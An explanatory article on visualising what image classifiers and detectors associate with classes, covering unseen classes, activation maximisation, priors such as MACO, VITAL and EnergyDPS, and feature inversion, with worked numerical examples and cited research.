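# Visualising what an image classifier associates with a class it has never seen

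## What is an unseen class, and what makes a detection suspicious?

An image classifier scores a picture against every category on a fixed list, such as "car" or "dog". An object detector does the same for regions of a picture and also reports where the object is. Both learn from labelled examples, and what they learn to associate with a category is stored in a large number of numerical parameters that nobody can read directly. One way to study these associations is to choose a category, or a set of the model's internal numbers, and compute a picture that makes the model produce it. Researchers use such pictures when a model reports an object that a person cannot find in the photograph, or when it recognises an *unseen class*, a category for which it had no training images.

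*HOGgles* (Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues, 2013) shows a photograph in which a detector reported a car, with a high score, in a patch of sea water. The detector used a hand-designed formula, HOG (histogram of oriented gradients), to turn each patch of the image into a list of numbers, or features, describing the directions of its edges. A simple classifier, trained on the standard PASCAL collection of photographs, then turned that list into a score for "car". When such detectors failed, some researchers blamed the features, some the training set, and others the learning algorithm.

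An explanation of the sea-water car has to identify which of these causes is responsible, because the remedies differ. More photographs may fix a poor training set, but they will do little if the features don't preserve the difference between a car and a wave. The explanation also has to specify what the patch and a car have in common in the detector's features, precisely enough to be tested. If it is correct, changing that property of the patch should lower the score.

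### From pixels to class scores

A colour photograph reaches a classifier as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A neural network passes this grid through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, applies a simple non-linear function (often one that replaces negative values with zero) and passes the result to the next. The list of numbers at any stage before the output is a *hidden representation* of the image, also called its features. In *CRAFT*, a method for explaining classifiers, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) write the network as two functions in sequence, $f(x) = h(g(x))$, where $g$ turns the image $x$ into a hidden representation and $h$ turns that representation into the output. If two images have the same $g(x)$, the network gives them the same output, however different they look to a person. HOG is a $g$ that people designed by hand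 rather than learned from data.

The last layer computes one weighted sum per class, the *class score* or logit. To get probabilities, most classifiers then apply a function called softmax, which raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total:

$$\hat{y}_j = \frac{e^{o_j}}{\sum_k e^{o_k}}$$

Here $o_j$ is the score of class $j$ and $\hat{y}_j$ its probability. The textbook chapter *Softmax Regression* works through a case with three classes. If an image gets the scores 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog, the exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35. They add up to about 13.1, so the probabilities are 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. Adding 5 to all three scores would not change the probabilities, because only the differences between scores matter. The gap of 1.2 between chicken and cat makes chicken $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3, times as probable.

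The probability of "chicken" can therefore rise while the chicken score stays the same. Subtracting 2 from the cat and dog scores raises the probability of chicken from 0.69 to 0.94. Bendale and Boult, in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, think this partly explains "fooling images", artificial pictures to which a network gives near-certain probability for a class they do not resemble. In many of them, the scores of the other classes were unusually low. So when computing a picture from a class, it matters whether the computation maximises the class's score or its probability.

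Training adjusts the parameters in small steps so that the labelled class becomes more probable. If the image above shows a chicken, the step pushes the chicken score up in proportion to 0.31 (1 minus the chicken probability) and pushes the cat and dog scores down in proportion to 0.21 and 0.10. Training therefore only pushes down the score of a class that never appears as a label.

A detector adds a search over regions of the image. *Object Recognition*, a chapter of a computer vision textbook, describes the usual three steps: propose candidate boxes, apply a classifier to the patch inside each box, and remove duplicates. In the simplest version, the program slides a window across the image at several sizes and decides "car" or "background" at each position. Training lowers the scores of boxes that overlap no labelled object, so the detector in the sea-water case could have rejected the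 water as background, but it still gave it a high score.

The user sets the score threshold above which something counts as a detection. Raising it removes false alarms but also loses real objects, and no practical threshold will remove a false alarm that scores higher than many real cars. The PASCAL benchmark usually counts a detection as correct only if the area it shares with a labelled box exceeds half the area the two cover together, so its error statistics combine badly placed boxes around real cars with cars detected in the sea.

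Detectors that use learned features still make such errors. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) used detectors to produce training data for models that describe images in words, and found that one of the detectors, OmDet, often reported objects that were not in the image.

### Four ways for a class to be unseen

The trainers may have *omitted* a class from the training images but kept it among the outputs. The network then has a score for the class, with its own weights, even though no training image had that label. Such a network can still recognise the class, although the argument above suggests it should do badly. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) trained a small network on the output probabilities of a larger one, leaving out every image of the digit 3, and the small network still recognised most 3s.

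Other classes exist for a model only as *words or attributes*. A zero-shot classifier accepts a new class from a description (say, a horse-like animal with stripes) and compares the image with that description. Some detectors work in a similar way. *DASH* (2025), a study of false reports by vision-language models, gave the detector OWLv2 an image and the name of an object, and used the result to check whether the object was there. A class defined this way is as vague as its name. In one image collection, "glasses" meant eyewear, but the pictures often contained drinking glasses or other glass objects. The detector could also apply a word more narrowly than people usually do, since it missed plush mice and coloured eggs. Its training data surely included pictures of ordinary mice and eggs, and for a detector of this type it is often hard to establish that a class was unseen.

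A *deleted* class is one that the model was trained on, but the model was later altered to behave as if it had never seen the class. Altering a model in this way is called class unlearning. The natural comparison is with a second model trained without images of the class. Low scores for the class do not prove that the deletion worked, because the altered model's earlier layers may still carry what they learned from images of it.

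An image may also belong to none of the model's classes. Most classifiers are built on the assumption that the images in use will come from the same distribution as the training images, which *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls the closed-world assumption. A food classifier built this way will assign a selfie to some kind of food. This is partly because the last layer divides the whole space of hidden representations into regions, one for each class, so an image unlike anything in training still lands in one of them. Bendale and Boult give the example of a photograph of rocks that a network labelled "baseball".

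The rocks got a probability of only 0.15, against 0.94 for a photograph of a real baseball, which suggests an easy cure: reject whatever scores low. Bendale and Boult tried this and found it a weak tool, because only a small fraction of images from unknown classes get low probabilities throughout. Researchers on *open set recognition*, the attempt to build classifiers that can answer "unknown", describe the underlying problem as open space risk. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, define it as a ratio:

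$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S} f(x)\,dx}$$

The function $f$ is 1 where the classifier reports a known class and 0 elsewhere, $S$ is the whole space under consideration, and $O$ is the part of $S$ far from any training example. The ratio therefore measures what fraction of the region assigned to known classes is far from any training example.

Geng and colleagues also sort classes by the information available during training. Classes with no images but some "side-information", such as attributes, are "unknown known classes", and those with neither are "unknown unknown classes". This scheme covers classes defined by words and classes outside the model. It doesn't cover deletion, which happens after training, and it fits the omitted 3 poorly, because information about 3s reached the small network through the larger one's probabilities for other digits. For explaining a detection,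 how information about the class could have reached the model seems to matter more than the absence of images alone.

### False alarms and unexplained successes

A detection is suspicious when it has a high score that a person cannot explain, either from the image or from what went into the training. The sea-water car is a *false alarm*. The image contains no car, so the problem is to find what triggered the detection. The recognised 3 is a *correct detection* that the training images do not explain, so the problem is to find where the ability came from. Images of the class may have been in the training set unnoticed, the information may have come from another network's outputs, or a deletion may have been incomplete.

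The model may instead be responding to something that merely accompanies the class. *Object Recognition* lists grass and blue sky as shortcuts for horses, streets for cars, and a blurry background for insects. A model that reports a horse in every meadow is correct only when a horse is there, so a correct detection of an unseen class can rest on the same evidence that causes a false alarm in another photograph. Test accuracy will not reveal this problem if the class and its usual background also appear together in the test photographs.

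A model cannot correctly detect a class that is missing from its outputs, so such a class can only cause false alarms for other classes. For a deleted class, the correct detections are the ones that need explaining.

A detection can also look suspicious because the person checking it is unsure what counts as the class or misses a small object. The same textbook chapter gives no firm answer on whether a toy car, or a car carved from a watermelon, is a car. In some of the images that people checked by hand for *DASH*, the mountain bikes were so small that they were hard to spot. It makes sense to rule out cases like these before computing anything.

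### Starting from a class, or from a detection

Visualisations are used to answer two questions. *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015) treats them as separate problems with a common mathematical form.

*Activation maximisation* searches for an image $x$ that makes $o_c(x)$, the score of class $c$, as high as possible, usually with an added requirement that the image look natural. It doesn't need a photograph to start from. *Feature inversion* starts from a photograph $x_0$ and searches for other images with nearly the same features, so that $g(x) \approx g(x_0)$. There are normally many such images. HOG, for instance, pools edge directions over small blocks, so an edge can shift slightly within its block without changing the features. In *Visualizing Object Detection Features*, Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2015) recovered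 several images from the features of a single photograph of a man, and the man's position shifted slightly from one image to the next.

Neither method can replace the other. An image that maximises the car score may contain wheels and windscreens, but that does not show that anything wheel-like was present in the water. Inversion does not use the class score, so it shows what information reached the classifier but not which part of it the classifier used.

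For the sea-water car, inversion is the natural place to start because it helps show whether the features or the classifier caused the error. If images recovered from the patch's features look like a car, the features have lost the difference between car and water, leaving the classifier little information to separate them. If the images look like water, the classifier and its training set are the more likely causes. For the omitted 3, there is no puzzling photograph to start from, so the question is what raises the score for "3".

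### What heat maps leave out

The more common way to explain a single detection is a heat map, which colours the photograph by how much each part contributed to the score. Some methods compute how the class score would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. Others cover parts of the image and record how the score changes. Both show where the influential pixels are but, as *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) points out, not what they represent.

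For the sea-water car this is close to useless, because the detector's box has already marked the place. Fel and colleagues give an example with a richer image, a picture of an astronaut on the moon that a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, classified as "shovel". A heat map highlighted part of the picture but didn't explain the error. Their method finds recurring patterns in the hidden representations of images that the network assigns to a class, and illustrates each pattern with crops from those images. For the astronaut it found "dirt" and "ski pants", the second typical of people shovelling snow from a driveway. The training images probably included no astronaut's trousers, and ski pants were the nearest thing in them.

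Heat maps can also be unreliable. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) cites earlier tests where some heat-map methods produced similar maps for a trained network and for one with random parameters, so those maps can hardly have reflected what the trained network had learned. The advantage of heat maps is that they mark parts of the actual photograph, whereas a computed image can contain things that were never in it. Some researchers combine the two, using attribution at a hidden layer to find which features mattered and where, and a visualisation to show what those features respond to.

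## How is an image computed from a class score?

Activation maximisation works like ordinary training with the roles exchanged. In training, a program shows images to the network and adjusts the network's parameters. To visualise a class, the program leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image. Let $s_c(x)$ be the score of class $c$ for image $x$ (the $o_c$ of the softmax formula). The program looks for

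$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big( s_c(x) - R(x) \big)$$

where the penalty $R(x)$ grows as $x$ looks less like a natural image. Without a penalty the answer usually looks like television static, and most research on the method has gone into choosing a better $R$ or finding something to put in its place.

### Climbing the score

The search starts from a grey image or from random noise. The program passes this image through the network, reads the class score, and then works backwards through the layers to find the gradient, which gives, for each number in the image, how fast the score would rise if that number increased slightly. It then moves the whole image a small step in that direction and repeats:

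$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\big(s_c(x) - R(x)\big)$$

The constant $\eta$ sets the step size. The program normally stops after a fixed number of steps; *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) uses 1,000. It may not have found the highest possible score by then, because a deep network's score has many separate peaks and the program climbs one that lies uphill from its starting image. A second run from different noise can therefore give a different picture of the same class.

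There is one case where the answer can be written down. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, $s_c(x) = w_c \cdot x + b_c$. The gradient is then $w_c$ for every image, so each step adds the same pattern and the score rises without limit. To get a finite answer, cap the energy of the image (the sum of its squared pixel values) at $E$. The product $w_c \cdot x$ equals the length of $w_c$ times the length of $x$ times the cosine of the angle between them, which is largest when the two point the same way:

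$$x^* = \sqrt{E}\,\frac{w_c}{\lVert w_c \rVert}$$

With two pixels, weights 3 and 4, and an energy of 1, the best image is (0.6, 0.8), and it adds 5 to the score. So the class visualisation of a linear classifier is its rescaled weight vector. If a car detector's score is a weighted sum of HOG features, the same argument gives a list of HOG features, and turning that list into a picture requires another method.

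In the linear case, training on ordinary labels lowers an omitted class's score by subtracting a small multiple of each training image from that class's weights. If the weights start at zero, they end up as the negative of a weighted sum of the other classes' images, so the visualisation of an omitted 3 would be a photographic negative of other digits blurred together. A deep network may not behave this way, because its classes share the earlier layers, but the linear case shows that a class visualisation can have some structure even when the model has learned nothing about the class itself.

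Researchers normally maximise the score and not the softmax probability, which can be high just because rival scores are low, as in the fooling images. For a linear classifier the difference is easy to see. The gradient of the logarithm of the probability is

$$w_c - \sum_k \hat{y}_k w_k$$

so the search adds the pattern for $c$ and subtracts the patterns of whichever classes are currently probable. A picture computed for "chicken" would then contain things that lower "cat". The gradient also shrinks towards zero as the probability of $c$ approaches 1, and the search stalls on an image that merely beats its rivals. Maximising the probability does make sense if the question is what separates one class from the others.

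### Why the network gives noise a high score

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers. Suppose that each number runs from 0 to 1 and that the score changes at a rate of 0.01 for each, upwards for some and downwards for others. If the program moves every number by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score, the change is barely visible, but the score rises by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 15. If the other scores stay the same, the odds of the class against each rival are multiplied by $e^{15}$, which is more than three million. Drawing an object raises the score much less directly, because thousands of pixels must change together in a particular arrangement, so the gradient does not favour it.

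The resulting patterns are usually fine-grained. Zhu and Cangelosi point out that the gradient often has large components at high spatial frequencies, meaning rapid changes from one pixel to the next, whereas natural images consist mostly of slow changes. Part of the cause is the network's architecture. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) note from earlier work that each convolutional block (a group of layers that apply the same small filters across the whole image) adds a checkerboard pattern to the gradient. They applied activation maximisation to the inside of an image generator. For one channel, the search reached an activation of 14.3, well outside the normal range of 3 to 5, but the picture was a jumble of fur, eyes and paws.

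The same weakness makes *adversarial examples* possible. These are photographs that a network misclassifies because of a tiny, deliberate change. Networks trained to resist such changes, called adversarially robust, give much more recognisable images without any image prior. In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues started from plain grey and maximised parts of a class score in a robust network. For the class "hummingbird", one of these parts produced a bird feeder. They write that an ordinary network would have given only meaningless noise. But a robust network is a different network from the one whose detection needs explaining. It is also less accurate, scoring 57.4% on ImageNet, where many ordinary networks exceed 80%.

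### Smoothness, shifts and rotations

The mildest remedy is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. The usual penalty is *total variation*:

$$R_{TV}(x) = \sum_{i,j} |x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j}| + |x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j}|$$

On a one-channel image of 224 by 224 pixels, a single sharp edge between black and white running from top to bottom adds 224 to the penalty. A checkerboard of black and white pixels adds about 100,000. The penalty therefore removes noise while allowing outlines, though it also discourages textures such as fur or grass. Some early methods blurred the image after every step, which also removed genuine edges. Others used a filter that blurs surfaces but keeps edges.

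A later variant smooths the gradient instead of the image. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, explain that fine detail can still build up if the gradient consistently pushes toward it, but brief fluctuations no longer show up in the image. In the version that Szokalski and Modrzejewski describe, the program splits the gradient into spatial frequencies, divides each component by its frequency, and reassembles it. This changes the path of the search but not the location of the score's maxima.

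Random shifts, rotations and changes of size are another way to reduce the noise. Before each step the program moves the image by a pixel or so, turns it by a few degrees, or enlarges it slightly, and computes the gradient for the altered version. A pattern that raises the class score only when it lines up exactly with the network's filters averages out over many steps, while an eye or a wheel remains because it still raises the score after being moved.

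By 2017 the standard method, developed by Chris Olah and two colleagues at Google and often called the Fourier method, combined about a dozen such transformations with a search over spatial frequencies that favoured the low ones. It worked well on the networks of its time, such as VGG, but Fel and colleagues found that it failed on newer and deeper ones however many transformations they added. They averaged the frequencies of visualisations for all 1,000 ImageNet classes on a vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes an image as a set of patches, and found far more energy at high frequencies than in real photographs. They did not find this excess in older networks.

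### Fixing the spatial frequencies

Their own method, MACO, replaces the penalty with a fixed constraint. The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with a *magnitude* (how strong it is) and a *phase* (where its crests lie). MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a collection such as ImageNet and lets the search change only the phases:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_\varphi\; \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[s_c\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big]$$

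Here $r$ holds the fixed magnitudes, $\varphi$ holds the phases, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image, and $\tau$ is a random alteration. Because the magnitudes are fixed, the image can never contain more fine detail than an average photograph. Fixing them is based on experiments in which people recognised objects mainly from phase. It also halves the number of values to search over and leaves only two alterations, random cropping and added noise.

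To compare methods, Fel and colleagues computed 500 class images on each of three networks and ran six other classifiers on them. These assigned the intended class to 48% to 97% of MACO's images and 20% to 64% of the Fourier method's, depending on the pair of networks. In a test with 174 people, participants who saw MACO's images were better than those who saw no images at predicting which of two partly covered photographs would get the higher score. Participants who saw the Fourier images did not do significantly better than those who saw none.

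Making the images more natural lowered their class scores. On one transformer, MACO's images reached an average class score of 5.1. Without the cropping and the noise, the score was 11.7, but the images were further from real photographs by both of the paper's measures. The Fourier method showed the same pattern, scoring 3.2 with these transformations and 12.4 without them. So a class visualisation made with any of these remedies is not the image that the network scores highest. Fel and colleagues also warn that showing a spurious feature may require an image whose frequencies are unlike those of natural photographs, and MACO rules such images out.

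### Matching photographs of the class

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until the network's responses to it have the same distribution as its responses to real photographs of the class, instead of maximising a score. It compares the responses separately for each channel, which is one filter's output over the whole image. For each photograph, it sorts the channel's responses across all positions by size, then averages the sorted lists. It sorts the new image's responses in the same way and penalises the squared differences between entries of the same rank. The repeated patterns typical of older visualisations disappear because a picture with, for example, twenty copies of a dog's eye would have far too many strong responses in the "eye" channel.

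Görgün and colleagues included DeepInversion in their tests, an older method that maximises the class output while matching feature statistics. They measured how often the visualised network assigned the images to the intended class, and how often CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, did.

| Images | ResNet50: own network | ResNet50: CLIP | ViT-L-16: own network | ViT-L-16: CLIP |
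|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 21.3% | 6.7% | 25.3% | 1.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 44.3% | 3.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | not applicable | not applicable |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 99.8% | 68.2% |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% | – | 64.8% |

The low figures for MACO are hard to reconcile with the earlier results, where other networks often recognised its images. The two groups used different networks and image sizes, which probably explains much of the gap, so neither set of numbers is a stable property of the method. The visualised network assigned all of DeepInversion's images to the intended class, but CLIP recognised fewer than a third of them. A perfect score from the network under study is therefore weak evidence that an image shows what a person would call the class.

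VITAL produces the clearest pictures of these methods, and in a study with 58 participants, people's own descriptions of its pictures came closest to the class names. But VITAL matches the network's responses to photographs of a class, so its pictures reproduce any shared features of the photographs that the network detects, whether or not they raise the class score. For units inside the network, Görgün and colleagues address this by weighting each response by its estimated relevance to the unit. Without this weighting, grass, which often appears behind birds, would turn up in the picture for a unit that responds to beaks. The main experiments on classes, however, match unweighted responses.

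A more basic obstacle for an unseen class is that the method needs photographs of the class. Someone investigating the omitted 3 could supply images of 3s from elsewhere, but a 3 in the result might then have come from those images. Activation maximisation needs only the model's output for the class, so it is still better suited to this purpose, even though its pictures are worse.

### Searching inside an image generator

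The strongest prior is a model that has learned to produce realistic images. In the version common from about 2016, a generator $G$ turns a short list of numbers $z$ into an image, and the program searches for the $z$ that gives the highest $s_c(G(z))$. The search can't return static because the generator can't draw it. Most recent work uses *diffusion models*, which start from pure noise and remove it in many small steps. DiffExplainer (2025), for instance, searches for a text prompt that makes a diffusion model draw images with a high activation. The prompt is a set of numbers that need not correspond to real words. Others have used diffusion guidance (DiG-IN) or inverted CLIP to study classes defined by words.

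Fel and colleagues and Görgün and colleagues both avoid learned generators because one cannot tell which parts of the picture come from the classifier and which from the generator. However, some prior is sometimes necessary. Szokalski and Modrzejewski began their searches from an image that already looked plausible. When they started without one, every channel they tried ended in high-frequency noise, even with all the penalties and random shifts described above available.

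### Sampling in proportion to activation

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced the search for a single best image with a probability distribution over images. Let $p(x)$ be the distribution of natural images and $a(x)$ the activation of the unit under study, which could be a class score. They draw images from

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\lambda a(x)}}{Z}$$

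where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula follows from a simple requirement. Among all distributions whose average activation is at least some level $m$, take the one closest to $p$, measuring distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of $\log(q/p)$ over images drawn from $q$. For any distribution $r$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,q) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_r[a] - \log Z$$

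We choose $\lambda$ so that $q$ has average activation $m$. Any other $r$ that meets the requirement then has a second term at least as large as $q$'s and a first term above zero, so $q$ is the closest.

The number $\lambda$ sets how much naturalness to give up for higher activation. Suppose 1% of natural images contain the pattern a unit responds to, and the unit's activation is 3 for those images and 1 for the rest. At $\lambda = 0$, $q$ is the same as $p$, so 1% of the samples contain the pattern. This rises to 7% at $\lambda = 1$ and 80% at $\lambda = 3$. As $\lambda$ grows further, the samples concentrate on the images with the highest activation. Noise can then return, because $p$ makes it improbable but not impossible.

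Finding the most probable image under $q$ means maximising $a(x) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\log p(x)$, which is the older method of activation maximisation with $R(x) = -\frac{1}{\lambda}\log p(x)$. A smoothness penalty is then a crude guess at $p$. But the most probable image can be quite unlike a typical one. If each pixel were drawn independently from a bell curve centred on mid-grey, the most probable image would be uniform grey, while practically every sample would be static. Zhou and colleagues argue that maximisation has the same problem with real images, producing pictures with extreme activation that represent nothing the unit usually responds to.

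Their method for drawing the samples, EnergyDPS, uses a diffusion model trained on ImageNet as a stand-in for $p$. At each denoising step the program:

1. predicts what the finished, noise-free image will look like,
2. computes the unit's activation on that prediction,
3. takes the ordinary denoising step, and
4. nudges the result in the direction that raises the activation, by an amount proportional to $\lambda$.

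This needs no extra training or text prompt, but it is an approximation. The proof that the samples follow $q$ applies to an ideal version whose correction at each noise level is unknown in practice, and the experiments also switched the nudge off once the activation passed a cap.

Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on DINOv3, a vision network that learns from unlabelled images. They computed pictures from features inside the network rather than from class scores. A second network had separated these features so that each responds to fewer different things. They brought all methods to similar activations on 100 randomly chosen features and compared the pictures using two automatic measures of image quality. EnergyDPS scored 0.58 on the first, MACO 0.42 and DiffExplainer 0.33. On the second, EnergyDPS scored 6.8, DiffExplainer 6.7 and MACO 4.5. Four people and two AI models also rated from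 1 to 4 how clearly each set of four pictures showed a common concept. The paper reports average human ratings of 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, though its table of individual raters gives slightly different averages (2.88, 2.02 and 1.79). The raters differed considerably on how much better EnergyDPS was. One gave EnergyDPS 2.90 and MACO 2.77 on average, while another gave them 3.57 and 1.02.

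The quality measures probably favour any method that uses a diffusion model. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the model with one trained only on faces, the pictures still beat MACO's on both measures, although most of the features presumably had nothing to do with faces. The ratings are better evidence, but a good image generator also makes pictures clearer.

The result for $\lambda$ is more useful for explaining detections. For one feature, samples with a low activation showed green surfaces and white lines, like a tennis court, mostly without a ball. Samples with a high activation always contained a tennis ball, on varying backgrounds. Someone using a method that shows only the maximum would have labelled this a ball feature, missed the court, and been unable to explain a false alarm on an empty court. A class score can replace $a$ in the formula, and Zhou and colleagues consider guidance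 by a class appropriate for finding its spurious features, but they did not test EnergyDPS for this.

### Google's dumbbells

The best-known inference about a training set from class visualisations is in *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (June 2015). They started from random noise and changed it little by little towards a chosen class. This worked poorly by itself, so they also required the image to have statistics similar to those of natural images, such as correlated neighbouring pixels. Bananas and several other classes were recognisable. The four images for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells, but with a muscular arm attached. They suggested that the network had perhaps never been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it, and that visualisation could help to correct such mistakes in training.

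A prior that only favours similar neighbouring pixels contains no information about arms, so the arm must have come from the network, which had presumably learned it from its training images. Using a modern diffusion model as the prior would have given a sharper picture but weaker evidence that the network associates arms with dumbbells, since the diffusion model might draw the two together because photographs often show them that way.

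The claim about the training set is stronger than the images can support. The post reports no check of the training photographs and does not identify the network. An arm could appear in the visualisation if arms were merely common in those photographs. Neuhaus and colleagues found a bird feeder visible in about 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird pictures, and part of one in another 15%, which was enough for networks to label feeders without birds as hummingbirds. If the network was trained on ImageNet, the arm is unlikely to come from the category's definition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes a dumbbell as two spheres joined by a short bar that serves as a handle, and does not mention an arm.

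The post also describes no test of how the arm affects the classification of ordinary photographs, though such a test would be easy. The network might miss a dumbbell lying on a rack, or classify a bent arm as a dumbbell. It might also do neither, because an arm adds only a little to the score of a dumbbell that is clearly visible.

Later researchers added these checks. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) altered photographs with a diffusion model to raise the score of a target class. Changes towards "bee" added features of flowers, because many of the training photographs show a flower much larger than the bee. Changes towards "tiger cat" produced a tiger's face, and the training images labelled "tiger cat" included actual tigers.

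Neuhaus and colleagues tested whether the suspected feature is enough on its own to make a classifier assign the class. They used visualisations to help find candidate features, then searched a separate collection of nine million photographs for ones that contained the feature but no object of the class. For each of 100 classes, they kept 75 photographs that at least two of four classifiers still assigned to the class and that two people confirmed did not contain the object. The collection shows that such a feature can be enough by itself, but not how often it is, because they kept only photographs that classifiers got wrong. "Dumbbell" is one of the 100 classes, so some feature that accompanies dumbbells can trigger the label when no dumbbell is present, at least in these newer networks.

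## How is an image recovered from a hidden representation?

Feature inversion starts from a list of features, $\phi = g(x_0)$, and looks for an image that produces the same list:

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \big( \lVert g(x) - \phi \rVert^2 + \lambda R(x) \big)$$

The first term adds up the squared differences between the candidate's features and the target. The second is an image prior, as in activation maximisation, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The search uses the features of the photograph $x_0$ but not the photograph itself. If $g$ discards colour, for example, the first term is the same for every colour, so the colour of the result depends on the prior and the starting image.

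### Three pixels and two features

Take an image of three pixels and a linear layer that computes two features from it:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The image (1, 1, 0) and its photographic negative, (0, 0, 1), both have the features (1, 1). They differ by (1, 1, −1), which $W$ sends to (0, 0). The vectors that a layer sends to zero make up its *null space*, and adding one of them to an image leaves the features unchanged. Every image of the form $(1-t,\, 1-t,\, t)$ therefore matches the target exactly.

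Choosing one of these images requires something other than the features. The image with the least energy is (1/3, 1/3, 2/3), neither of the two we began with. The smoothest is (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), a uniform grey. Without a prior, the result depends on the starting image, because the gradient of the first term never has a component along (1, 1, −1). A search from black ends at (1/3, 1/3, 2/3), and one from (1, 0, 0) ends at (2/3, 2/3, 1/3).

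Shu (2026), in *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, describes the same situation in deep networks, where many images match the features, and the starting point, the prior and the path of the search determine which one is found. Deep networks also discard information in ways that a linear layer does not, for example by replacing negative values with zero or keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. AlexNet, an early convolutional network trained on ImageNet, turns about 155,000 pixel values into 1,000 class scores.

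### Searching for one image at a time

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, ran this search on every layer of a close copy of AlexNet. The search started from random noise and took several hundred gradient steps, averaging each gradient with recent ones to steady the direction. The prior kept pixel values within their normal range and penalised the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. Ordinary total variation, which uses unsquared differences, left isolated spikes in the image. Squaring removed the spikes but blurred the edges.

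The remaining mismatch in features, measured as a percentage of the average distance between the features of two different photographs, rarely exceeded 20%, and was 8.5% for the final class scores. Images recovered from the convolutional layers looked like increasingly fuzzy photographs, while those from the last layers showed parts of the original photograph rearranged. For example, the search produced several flamingos at different positions and sizes from the features of one flamingo photograph. Five different pictures computed from the same 1,000 class scores were "practically equivalent" for the network.

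One test image was an abstract pattern that belonged to no ImageNet class. Its distinctive visual features were still recognisable in the images recovered from every layer, including the class scores. So at least in this case, the network had not simply replaced an unfamiliar input with the features of a familiar object.

An image can match the target features closely and still look unnatural. When Mahendran and Vedaldi reduced the weight of the smoothness penalty by a factor of 100, the mismatch at the last layer fell from 8.5% to 5.3%, but the results barely resembled natural images. Activation maximisation involves the same trade-off between naturalness and score.

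### Training a decoder

A second approach does the heavy computation in advance. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, computed the features of the ImageNet training photographs and trained a second network, the decoder, to predict each photograph from its features by minimising the squared pixel error. The trained decoder produced an image in one pass, which took about 5 milliseconds, compared with about 6 seconds for a search on similar hardware. The decoder doesn't need the gradient of $g$, so it also works for hand-designed features that have no gradient.

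When several photographs could have produced the same features, the answer with the smallest expected squared error is their average, weighted by how common each is:

$$\hat{x}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,x \mid g(x) = \phi\,]$$

If (1, 1, 0) is three times as common in the training images as (0, 0, 1), the best decoder outputs (0.75, 0.75, 0.25) for the features (1, 1), an image that may never have occurred. Blur in a decoder's output therefore shows where photographs with the same features differ.

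The average in this example still has the right features, but only because the layer is linear. The feature $|x_1 - x_2|$, which measures how much two pixels differ but not which is brighter, is nonlinear. It equals 1 for both of the images (1, 0) and (0, 1) but 0 for their average, (0.5, 0.5), so the decoder's picture lacks the edge that both images contain.

How well a method performs thus depends on whether one measures the error in features or in pixels. For HOG features, Mahendran and Vedaldi's search had a feature mismatch of 28%, against 66% for the faster method in *HOGgles*, which uses paired dictionaries of features and image patches. Dosovitskiy and Brox found the two methods almost equal in pixel error, at 0.63 and 0.61 of the average distance between photographs. Their own decoder, trained to reduce pixel error, reached 0.24.

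The search had lost the colour and position of objects when inverting AlexNet's last layers, but Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder recovered the colours and rough layout even from the class scores. Both methods worked from nearly identical features, so the information was available to the search too. Features may therefore still contain information that is missing from one inverted image.

They examined colour with a photograph of a red apple, which they recoloured green and blue. The decoder reproduced the colour of each version from the class scores. They then reconstructed images from the scores in two ways, first with the five highest set to zero and then with all but those five set to zero. The quality of the image depended mostly on the low scores of the many classes the network had not chosen. A classifier's output can therefore carry far more information about an image than the image's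 label does. This is relevant to the small network that recognised 3s after training on another network's outputs.

Some of what appears in a decoder's images comes from its training photographs. Dosovitskiy and Brox computed HOG features from greyscale images, yet the decoder usually coloured grass, trees, sky and sea correctly, though it left some people grey and occasionally used a wrong colour. When they replaced the features of AlexNet's fully connected layers with random numbers, the decoder still produced fairly realistic images. A realistic image therefore doesn't prove that the features came from a real one.

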